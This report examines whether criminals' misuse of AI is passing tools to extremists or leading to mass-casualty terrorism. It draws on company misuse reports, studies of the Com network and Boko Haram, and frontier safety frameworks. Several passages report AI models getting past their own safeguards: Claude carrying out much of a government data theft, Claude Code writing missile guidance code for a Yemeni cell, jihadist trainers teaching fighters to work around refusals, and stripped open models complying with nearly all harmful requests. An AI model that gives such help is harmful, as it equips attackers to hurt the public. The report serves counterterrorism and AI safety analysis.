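# Does criminal misuse of AI lead to catastrophic terrorism?

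## Criminals, terrorists and the routes by which AI could link them

Criminals use AI systems to break into computer networks, run frauds and extort money. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes a small group of fairly unskilled hackers who used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, a theft that became public in February 2026. Terrorists and other violent extremists also use AI, mainly for translation and propaganda, and more recently for planning attacks. Researchers disagree about whether criminal use of AI contributes to terrorist use, and in particular whether it is becoming a route to terrorist attacks that kill very large numbers of people.

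The answer affects where governments and companies should put their effort. If extremists get their AI tools from criminals, police can cut the supply by going after the sellers, and analysts who track cybercrime need to work with those who track extremism. Neves argues that AI companies currently do these two jobs largely separately. If terrorists go straight to the AI systems, arresting sellers achieves little. Prevention then depends on AI companies' safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts for suspicious use. If AI changes terrorism only a little, the money may do more good in older counterterrorism work, such as surveillance, informants and controls on explosives.

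### Crime, terrorism and the cases in between

Criminal misuse of AI means using AI to break the law for money, status or harassment, without a political or ideological aim. Planning a bombing with a chatbot is also a crime, so without the last condition every terrorist use of AI would count as criminal misuse, and the report's question would be trivial.

Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, that serves a political, religious or other ideological purpose and is aimed at an audience beyond the immediate victims. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls it a violent form of propaganda whose whole purpose is to create fear. A lone attacker plans and carries out such violence without orders from a group, though many lone attackers are in contact with plenty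 of other people online.

Some violent people fit these definitions badly. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", whose goals come mainly from hatred of society and who hope to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. They have no programme to win anyone over to. But the FBI's definition still includes a political, social or religious goal, so it is reasonable to treat their attacks as terrorism. They matter more to this subject than their numbers suggest because, as Byman and Subrahmanian point out, they have no supporters whom they want to avoid killing, unlike even very brutal groups.

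### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Catastrophic terrorism is terrorism that kills far more people than ordinary attacks do. There is no agreed death toll above which an attack counts as catastrophic. The most explicit attempts to set one are in AI companies' safety frameworks, which list the dangers each company tests its models for and explain what it will do if it finds them.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, changed its line twice in under a year. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August of that year put the line at a hundred deaths. In December xAI (2025) replaced this with the definition in a new Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The version that xAI (2026) brought into force on 30 June has no casualty figure at all. OpenAI keeps two lines at the same time. One is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own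 policy. The other, far lower, is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

| Framework | People harmed | Financial damage | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| xAI, December 2025 (California's definition) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | A single incident in which a model does one of three listed things |
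| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Four areas of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | A single incident |

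The answer can depend on whether "catastrophic" means at least fifty deaths or thousands. The 2016 lorry attack in Nice, which killed 86 people with a hired vehicle as the main weapon, meets the lower threshold. Almost no terrorist attacks in history meet the higher one except those of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. The claim that AI makes catastrophic terrorism more likely is much easier to support at the lower threshold, so anyone making it should say which threshold they mean.

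Fifty is now the closest to a common standard, since Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal of June, also recommended a definition in line with California's. OpenAI says it deliberately set its threshold higher to give the worst risks the attention they deserve. That threshold may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

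California's definition restricts how the harm occurs as well as setting its minimum scale. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. On a plain reading, the definition would exclude a mass shooting that a chatbot helped to plan, however many people died, and a lethal cyberattack that human criminals directed with AI help.

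The companies' strongest safeguards have a similar focus. In its December framework, xAI promised heightened safeguards against requests that risked terrorism or large-scale violence of any kind, as well as requests concerning weapons of mass destruction. The corresponding passage of the June version mentions only weapons of mass destruction, so a would-be gunman's requests fall under the general rule that the model should decline clearly criminal requests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will maintain a set level of protection at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but it only recommends some other measures to the industry as a whole.

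A billion-dollar loss can also meet several of these definitions without a single injury. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of Meta's framework that counted widespread economic damage from fraud and scams among its "catastrophic outcomes". That may be sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't help identify catastrophic terrorism, which is distinguished by the deaths it causes.

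None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared combined the severity of a harm with its probability. A company could set a threshold of a hundred deaths without saying whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing it. Estimating that chance requires a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps and with what resources. It also requires figures for how often people try, how often they succeed and how many people die when they do.

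### Four routes

General overviews of AI risk tend to put deliberate harm under a single heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several of these overviews, which use headings such as "misuse", "malicious use" and "bad actors". A heading like this covers at least four different sequences of events.

In the transfer route, criminals may sell or give AI tools to people who want to kill. A market for criminal tools and skills already exists, known as cybercrime-as-a-service, where buyers can purchase or rent what they lack. Neves found sellers in extremist channels advertising AI tools for harassment and for exposing people's private details. For a sale to lead to catastrophic terrorism, the buyer must want mass death and the tool must help to cause it. Software for finding someone's address does not obviously do that.

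Criminals may also turn to ideological violence themselves, using their skills rather than selling them. The usual example is the Com, a loose online network whose members take part in hacking, sexual extortion, harassment and real-world violence. According to Neves, members of two of the best-known hacking groups, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, also belong to nihilistic extremist groups.

An attack for profit may kill many people indirectly. Extortionists who lock a hospital's computers want a ransom, but patients may die while the systems are down. If enough patients died, the crime would be a catastrophe but not terrorism, because the attackers had no ideological purpose.

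Finally, terrorists and lone attackers may use AI directly rather than through criminals. CSIS cites a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly linked the main suspect to a branch of al Qaeda and alleged that the suspect had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about making a weapon.

Criminal misuse of AI leads to catastrophic terrorism only if criminals pass tools to people who then kill on a large scale, or become such people themselves. A ransom attack with many victims would show that AI crime can be catastrophic, and a terrorist who killed hundreds with a chatbot's help would show that AI can help terrorists, but in neither case would the crime have led to the terrorism. The distinction matters because people often argue from one to the other without showing that they are linked.

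Real cases will be harder to classify. Terrorist groups borrowed methods from organised crime long before chatbots existed, and CSIS expects AI to help them raise money through fraud, since many groups need cash more urgently than exotic weapons. A group that runs its own AI-assisted scam is using AI directly, while one that rents the scam from professional fraudsters is using the transfer route. An outside observer may be unable to tell which happened.

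### What the criminal adds

A tool can pass from a criminal to an extremist without making the extremist more capable. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available means, such as web search, books or human helpers. The size of the uplift depends on which alternatives are used for comparison. OpenAI assesses whether a model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, nearly everything chatbots have added since then counts as uplift. A comparison with what the same novice could find today, including other AI models, would give a smaller figure for any single product. xAI's December framework was closer to this second approach, since it allowed answers on dangerous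 subjects where the information was already easy to find by an internet search.

Any assessment of the transfer route has to consider what an extremist could get without the criminal, much of which is free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. By CSIS's count, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generating models on 26 May 2026. Byman and Subrahmanian add that the independent developers of many open models have had little incentive to build in protections, and that the newest open models are probably not far behind those of the large companies.

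Downloading a model also removes most of a company's safeguards. In its safety policy's change history, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers: access controls, filters during a conversation, later monitoring, and rapid repairs when someone gets round the rest. Each layer depends on the company running the model on its own computers. A person who runs a model at home can retrain it, and no company sees the conversation.

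Free models weaken the case for the transfer route, because an extremist who can download a capable system has less reason to pay for one. The route remains possible, though, because criminals also sell things that a download does not include, such as working methods, instructions and access to other people's accounts. Neves gives the example of Storm-2139, a cybercrime group that sold access to hijacked Microsoft AI accounts along with detailed guidance on using them. Its customers wanted sexual images of celebrities, so the case does not show whether the same kind of trade could supply someone who wants to kill hundreds of people.

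### Three views

Neves and Emily Klein, colleagues at Moonshot, an organisation that monitors violent extremism online, argue that cybercriminals and violent extremists are converging and that AI tools and skills are passing from the criminals to the extremists. AI companies, including OpenAI, base their safety frameworks on the view that terrorists could get dangerous help directly from a model, especially with biological and chemical weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but to leave most of the practical obstacles to mass killing in place.

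These views overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Neves and Klein document tools used for harassment, extortion and hacking, and someone can accept all of their evidence and still doubt that this misuse leads to mass death. Byman and Subrahmanian want sustained vigilance against biological attack because even a small probability matters when the consequences would be so large. The sharper disagreement is about how far AI has removed the obstacles that used to stop people who wanted to kill on that scale, and whether criminals have anything to do with it.

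## The view that criminals are passing AI tools to violent extremists

Neves and Klein begin by saying that criminals use AI with much more skill, and on a much larger scale, than extremists do. Extremists have become more interested in AI, however. In June 2025 Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's Afghan branch, told supporters that AI was a morally neutral tool and suggested which products to use. Islamic State supporters have since asked each other for advice on "dark" language models, which are chatbots without the usual safeguards.

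The rest of the argument is about how extremists could catch up with criminals. Criminals sell tools that a buyer with little training can operate. Some people belong to both criminal and extremist groups, and can share what they know between them. Sellers also now advertise AI tools in extremist channels, for purposes that extremists care about. If all of this is right, extremists have little need to develop AI tools themselves, because criminals will develop them first and pass them on.

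### How far ahead the criminals are

The theft of Mexican government records is the main example. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attackers' conversations with Claude while searching the internet for signs of hacking. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* summarises the company's technical report of April 2026. A small group broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Just over a thousand prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and carried out about three-quarters of the remote hacking. The attackers used ChatGPT to interpret the data they had stolen from 305 servers. Gambit concluded that AI lets a few people work at the speed and scale of a much larger team.

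Parts of this account are disputed. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and OpenAI said its models had refused the attackers' requests. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story, which it released on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Its figure of 195 million identities is well above Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably counts records rather than living people. But the core of the story seems sound, because Anthropic investigated, acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards, and banned the accounts.

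The attackers' skill matters more to the transfer argument than the number of records, because an extremist would find the operation harder to copy if it needed real expertise. Neves and Klein regard the attackers as fairly unskilled. Neither news account describes them that way, although Gambit did not think they worked for a foreign government.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides broader evidence, covering misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the financially motivated cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of the supplier's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, bulk theft began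 within hours of first access. Operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report had stolen data from hotel-booking and financial platforms, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

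Anthropic concludes from cases like these that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". AI now does much of the work that once separated state-backed teams from individuals, so attackers differ mainly in what they want. Neves and Klein's argument depends on a similar claim, because extremists have plenty of intent but have mostly lacked the skill.

Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, so they show what misuse is possible but give little idea of how common it is. People still picked the targets, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. The financially motivated attackers were after data and money, and whether such attacks can kill is a separate question.

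Neves and Klein add two figures from security companies. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, and Flashpoint found a 1,500% rise in online discussion of malicious AI use between November and December 2025. The second figure measures only discussion, over a single month, and neither figure compares criminals with extremists. The individual intrusions are better evidence that criminals are ahead of extremists, since nobody has documented extremists doing anything similar on that scale.

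### Buying what one cannot build

Cybercrime-as-a-service divides an attack among specialists. One person steals passwords, another writes the software, a third rents it out with instructions, and the customer needs only money and a target. Neves and Klein describe a March 2026 advertisement on a hacking forum for an automated calling system. The seller says the AI phones people, talks to them, and then ranks them by how likely they are to fall for a scam. Neves and Klein suggest that extremists could use it for recruitment or harassment, but they do not report that any have.

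Criminals now steal and sell access to AI. Anthropic describes thieves who collect AI account credentials and sell them through brokers to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. Stolen accounts appeal to attackers because someone else pays the bill and the activity appears to come from the rightful owner. A banned user, including an extremist, could regain access to a leading model this way.

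This market is not very reliable, though. One group that Anthropic investigated offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their account details. An extremist buying AI tools could easily be swindled in the same way, so an advertisement is weak evidence that the product works or even exists.

### The Com and 764

Crime and terrorism overlapped before chatbots existed, and Neves and Klein consider the Com the most important present-day form of that overlap. The FBI (2025) estimates that the Com has thousands of current or recent members, typically aged between 11 and 25, and divides it into three branches. Hacker Com breaks into networks and steals cryptocurrency. Extortion Com mainly exploits children. In Real Life Com arranges physical violence, which often grows out of online feuds. Swatting, making a false emergency call so that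 armed police go to someone's home, is common in all three.

Many members are active in more than one branch and keep contacts in the others whose skills might be useful. In a companion warning about Hacker Com, the FBI describes people who start in the violent branch, befriend hackers, learn from them and begin hacking while staying in the violent branch. Others spend their hacking profits in the extortion branch. Members also sell technical services, including swatting. This is the clearest official description of skills and money moving between criminals and violent extremists, although it concerns ordinary hacking skills rather than AI.

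The best-known extortion group is 764. Bradley Cadenhead, a Texan, founded it at 15 with help from a friend he had met through Minecraft, and is now serving an 80-year sentence. Members befriend children on games and social media, persuade them to send sexual images, and then use the images to blackmail them into sending more, injuring themselves or hurting animals. According to Argentino's *Beyond the Headlines*, members do this for "clout", or standing within the network, and newcomers must commit and record a crime before the inner groups will admit them. Extremist symbols are common in the network, but Argentino regards ideology as a secondary motive at most. Governments have nonetheless begun to treat the group as terrorist, and Canada listed it as a terrorist entity in December 2025.

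Neves and Klein write that cases connected with the Com have harmed at least 5,040 people or entities in five years. Argentino's study of 194 arrests in 29 countries between 2020 and 2025 gives the same total and breaks it down as follows.

| What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|
| People sexually exploited or coerced into self-harm | 2,776 |
| People targeted by swatting | 1,531 |
| Victims of cybercrime | 646 |
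| Animals injured | 43 |
| Properties damaged | 28 |
| Victims killed | 14 |
| Perpetrators killed or injured | 2 |

The true harm is certainly greater, because many victims never come forward and Argentino could not get full records in 65 of the cases. The breakdown still shows that members of the Com usually hurt people one at a time. The fourteen deaths over five years total fewer than the fifty that some AI companies use as the threshold for a single catastrophe. Argentino also cautions that some of those arrested were only cybercriminals or only child abusers, so the number of arrests does not measure how many people are both criminals and extremists.

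The FBI now has more than 450 cases of nihilistic violent extremism, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to ČT24's *Nutil nezletilé k pornu a sebepoškozování, dvě se zabily*, a Czech television report. Some of that rise may come from the FBI looking harder.

### What courts and police have confirmed

Much of the early evidence for shared membership came from journalism. Krebs on Security's *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and The Com* (2024) compared account names across chat channels and found well-known hackers in groups devoted to tormenting teenagers. One was a British 17-year-old whom police had arrested over the 2023 attack on the MGM casinos in Las Vegas. A Telegram account linked to him had appeared in channels for extorting young people, and its owner had earlier belonged to the hacking group LAPSUS$. Matching accounts is a reasonable method but not proof, and some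 of the people in the article had not been convicted.

The case of Richard Ehiemere, a Londoner, provides firmer evidence. In early 2025 a British court convicted him of fraud and of offences involving indecent images of children, committed when he was 17. According to WiredGov's *Man who downloaded child sexual abuse images as a teen is sentenced*, investigators found hundreds of log-ins from Ehiemere's home to an account that had shared stolen passwords. The account also had access to CVLT's channels, which The Record's *London member of ‘Com’ network convicted of making indecent images of children* describes as belonging to a Com group linked to the blackmail of teenage girls. A computer at the house held 142 lists of stolen log-in details.

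The evidence in an American case is less complete. The US Department of Justice's *Wisconsin man sentenced* confirms that Kya Nelson pleaded guilty to hacking offences after a group broke into people's home security cameras. Krebs on Security, rather than the department, identified Nelson as an active member of CVLT.

Police descriptions of the network fit these cases. Britain's National Crime Agency said in March 2025 that membership was so loose and fluid that individual offenders committed many different kinds of crime. The crimes it listed for the network as a whole include hacking, fraud, extremism, serious violence and child sexual abuse.

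Help Net Security's *The Com recruiter who helped train others to terrorize young girls jailed* (2026) reports that Beau-Jack Mensforth, who was sentenced to fourteen and a half years, told police that the job was mainly to recruit leaders, whom others would then teach to extort girls. So at least one of these groups trained people deliberately, but it taught them manipulation and blackmail, which do not require AI.

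The evidence of an interest in mass killing comes from the prosecution of Kyle Spitze, a member of 764 from Tennessee, who received a 77-year sentence in August 2026. Phillips (2026), in *DOJ*, quotes a senior Justice Department official who said that Spitze wanted to bring down society through terrorism and extorted victims into acts that included "mass casualty events". His sentence was for crimes involving child sexual abuse material and videos of animal cruelty. The official's statement supports the claim that some members want mass death, but the official did not describe an attack that took place or a tool bought from a hacker.

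Methods have also moved in the opposite direction, from abusers to thieves. Unit 221B's *Harassment, scare tactics, why victims should never pay ShinyHunters* traces the collective's way of pressuring companies to old guides for blackmailing girls. The security firm thinks the collective's members learned from the same methods. If so, methods pass between the two groups as easily as Neves and Klein believe, though this exchange made criminals crueller and did not make extremists more capable.

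Another possible explanation for the shared membership is that hackers and extremists come from the same online spaces, in which case neither group need be supplying the other. Graeme Biggar, the head of the National Crime Agency, said in a speech reported in Q Radio's *Toxic online spaces turning teenagers into cyber criminals, sex offenders and terrorists* that the same online spaces were turning teenagers into all three. A document from the Council of the EU puts the Com at the centre of nihilistic violence but warns that the acts are so varied that a common source is hard to verify.

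### AI tools on offer to extremists

Neves and Klein monitored advertisements in extremist channels themselves, which is the most original part of their work. One Com channel used a version of the Islamic State flag to announce a partnership with the developer of an unfinished product. The channel advertised help with tracing cryptocurrency, an AI assistant that would search databases for "victims", and AI agents to control malicious software on a victim's computer.

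Another product promised to "dox in seconds", meaning to find and expose someone's private details. Its website now looks like that of any small software company, with several price levels and a member login page. An earlier version of the site listed the administrator of a Com channel involved in sexual extortion as a contact. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the transfer route, because it connects a commercial tool to a person inside the extremist network. Promoters also give some tools away. Neves and Klein take this as a sign that money is not the only aim, though free samples are also an ordinary way to find paying customers.

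A guide that circulated in a nihilistic extremist channel in March 2026 combined instructions for bombs and mass shootings with advice on extortion, password theft and avoiding the police. Someone who wants to kill a large number of people may therefore be reading the same channels where others learn to hack. But the guide was not an AI tool, and it does not show that the AI products on sale would help with a bombing.

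Neves and Klein document the supply of AI tools on the criminal market. They do not identify a buyer, or a victim whose attacker depended on one of these tools, and they cite no mass-casualty attack that relied on one. Argentino lists several attacks and attempted attacks by nihilistic extremists in Australia, Europe and the United States, but does not attribute any of them to such a tool.

Attackers can also build tools with a commercial model such as Claude, instead of using free models or buying from criminals. Anthropic's cases include a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media outlets in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to build a search site for exposing people affiliated with a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data. Similar doxxing tools are on sale in Com channels, but the activist did not have to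 buy one. Anthropic's evidence therefore counts both for and against the transfer argument.

### Whether anyone would notice

Neves and Klein would probably reply that cases are missing because few people are in a position to see them. They argue that AI companies handle cybercrime and extremism separately and concentrate on cybercriminals in their public reports on misuse. Anthropic's September report supports this to some extent. Its seven headings include cyber operations, fraud and two kinds of weapons, but not violent extremism. If one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also belonged to 764, Anthropic could easily have reported the case as a financial crime.

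The reply is weaker for a large attack than for a small one. After a massacre, investigators seize phones and computers and reconstruct what the attacker read, bought and asked for, so they would have a good chance of finding any tool the attack depended on. Police forces are also less divided than the companies. The FBI and the National Crime Agency already describe the Com as mixing hacking, abuse and violence. Neves and Klein themselves point out that many American fusion centres, which share intelligence between federal, state and local agencies, have added cybercrime to their original work on terrorism.

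It is much easier to miss earlier and smaller events, such as a sale, an abandoned plot, or a harassment campaign that local police record as ordinary crime. The lack of reported cases of such events is weak evidence against the transfer route, though it is not evidence for it. Neves and Klein want AI companies to publish reports on misuse that is both criminal and extremist. Such reports could reveal whether the customers for these tools include people planning to kill, which advertisements alone cannot show.

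## The view that terrorists get AI help directly and do not need criminals

The simplest objection to Neves and Klein is that an extremist who wants help from AI can ask a chatbot directly. People who make this objection may still take the danger seriously. If mainstream chatbots and open-weight models are cheap and open to anyone, they could help terrorists kill more people even if criminal go-betweens add little. CSIS expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial products and open-source tools rather than advanced systems of their own.

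Dealing with a criminal is also risky. The seller may be a swindler or a police informant, and in any case one more person knows that something is going on. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, argues that future AI could make bombers harder to detect, partly because they would have less need to contact other people for support. A careful plotter would therefore have good reason to avoid the market that Neves and Klein describe. Using a commercial chatbot still leaves a record with the company, but a plotter can avoid that by running a model on their own computer. Some people have removed the safety training from open models, and The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* describes a test in which two such models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

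Some of Neves and Klein's own observations fit this view. According to DW, they saw extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Extremists who share a subscription get access from OpenAI and don't need a hacker. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* looks for the causes of such an attack in mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. If terrorists use the models directly, prevention would have to start with those mistakes.

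Until recently there was little evidence that organised groups used AI for much beyond propaganda. In June 2025, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as new and unsophisticated, giving the example of a Nigerian group that used it to edit videos and messages. Researchers had mostly relied on what such groups left online, where propaganda is easier to see than military planning.

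### What former Boko Haram members described

Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). ISWAP belongs to Islamic State's global network. *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a July 2026 study by University of Cambridge terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, examines how the factions use AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, including commanders and fighters, from both factions.

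Accounts of the study give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* dates the latest to mid-2025. Juelich, the study's author, gives the dates in passing as summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, written after a review of the full 93-page study, also gives 2025 to 2026.

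The earlier dates probably refer to the period the former members were describing. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* says the methods they recounted were generally those used up to the end of 2024. Most of these members had therefore probably left by about then, although some described training in 2025.

They named six mainstream systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The group switched freely between them. Before an attack, members asked for help with planning, identifying and repairing captured weapons, and designing explosive devices. During operations they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards about what had gone wrong. They also used AI for surveillance, logistics, drones and keeping their communications secret.

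Both factions set up special units that managed the accounts and trained commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* says the units had five to 20 people, and Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report, mentions a JAS unit of 23 that worked in a solar-powered building. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back an answer.

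These units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They could judge whether an answer made sense and had the materials to test it. Their experience is fairly weak evidence of what a chatbot would do for an angry teenager with no such background.

All of this concerned guns, bombs, drones and raids. Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons, and according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some said the group had considered them. That is a reason to worry about what the group might ask AI in future, but considering a weapon is not the same as having a programme to build one. In an extract carried by Homeland Security Newswire, Juelich accepts that the known cases have not yet reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. In an interview for Washington Examiner's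 *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich called AI an "operational assistant" and argued that the focus on chemical and biological weapons draws attention away from how groups actually use AI.

### Trainers from Islamic State

The skills came from other jihadists. Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign Islamic State operatives visited their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. Eurasia Review's *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up In Nigeria* says the instructors came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. They supplied laptops with encryption software and paid subscriptions, taught people how to phrase requests and deal with refusals, and gave advice afterwards.

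JAS, which is not part of Islamic State, said it had received training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups by the same routes that weapons skills and battlefield tactics have long followed. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the transfer argument, because a terrorist organisation acquired AI skills systematically from other terrorists.

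The interviews also count slightly against the idea that anyone can simply log on. ISWAP needed outsiders to provide the equipment, pay for the accounts and help when a chatbot refused, so the group had a go-between, though not a criminal one. The interviews are good evidence that organised terrorists can do without criminals, but much weaker evidence that they can do without help. A commander in a camp in Nigeria also would not necessarily know where the trainers had learned their methods, some of which could have come from hackers.

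Islamic State's supporters elsewhere get their guidance online. The Afghan branch's June 2025 recommendations were an early example. More recently, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism nonprofit, gained access to a technical forum for Islamic State supporters and found members teaching each other how to use AI and get past its restrictions. Dnews also reports that United Nations officials warned the Security Council in February about growing use of advanced AI by Islamic State and its affiliates.

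Guidance of this kind partly supports the view that terrorists get AI help directly, because it sends followers to AI systems rather than to a seller. But it is mainly evidence of interest. A forum post doesn't show whether readers got a useful answer from an AI system or tried to act on it. The same supporters also asked about "dark" language models, which suggests that some would use a criminal product if they trusted it.

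### How far to trust the interviews

The study depends on what people remember. Premium Times notes that it contains no forensic evidence or platform records that tie Boko Haram to any of the six systems, and Juelich acknowledges that several claims could not be corroborated. People who have left an armed group may misremember, repeat camp rumours or tell an interviewer what seems most interesting. But Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and spoke to most people more than once or at length. Members of two enemy factions also gave similar accounts of units and training, which makes it unlikely that they all invented them.

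How much AI helped is far less certain. The study does not compare Boko Haram with a similar group that lacked AI, and Juelich says it cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, although the study reports that former members believe it did. One of them said that the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The group might have learned this from the losses alone. Google told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Indian Express, that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses too vague to result in misuse. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but a former fighter is not well placed to judge what an ordinary web search would have produced.

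In the study's best-known episode, trenches around a Nigerian army base had stopped an assault by ISWAP fighters on motorcycles, so commanders asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), 18 fighters reportedly died while practising and eight mastered the jump, after which the group got across. Another commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, but the 18 deaths suggest that the fighters still learned by trial and error.

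The database's editor has tried to match the story to a November 2024 attack on the town of Kukawa, in which fighters did cross defensive trenches. A Nigerian news report from the time does not mention AI, though a reporter at the scene could not have seen what the attackers had asked a chatbot. The match makes the assault more believable but does not confirm the chatbot's part in it.

Factors other than AI could explain Boko Haram's recent successes. ISS Africa's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* emphasises spying, which generally precedes the factions' attacks. By its count, ISWAP carried out more than 200 attacks in an offensive that began in early 2025 and killed at least 500 people, or two or three per attack if these minimum figures are about right. That average could hide a few very large attacks, but it gives no sign that two years of AI training had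 made ISWAP's raids catastrophic, even at the lower threshold of about fifty deaths in a single incident.

The evidence also comes from older models, but that is not a reason to expect less danger now. Meta objected that the research relied on earlier versions of its product, and other companies said their safeguards had improved since. The study did not examine whether the group's methods would work on current systems. But models have become much more capable since 2024, so a group that got past today's safeguards would get much better answers.

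It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other groups. Boko Haram is large, experienced and unusually quick to adapt, and Islamic State backs one of its factions. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces, and the separate training of JAS suggests that the practice extends beyond those affiliates. That inference is sensible but untested, and Juelich has called for studies of other groups. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the interviews were "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable alongside what companies and intelligence agencies know.

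### Weapons engineers in northern Yemen

Anthropic has the kind of records that the Boko Haram study lacks. Its September report describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working simultaneously on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and another missile with several variants. The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude together, assigning one to write guidance software, another to do research and a third to check the first one's work.

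Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

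The case is strong evidence that an armed group can get specialised work directly from a leading commercial model. No criminal appears in Anthropic's account. Claude did a skilled job that the cell would otherwise have had to recruit someone for, which is well beyond the questions and answers that Boko Haram's former members described. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of a non-state group replacing an engineering team with an AI coding tool to improve ballistic missiles.

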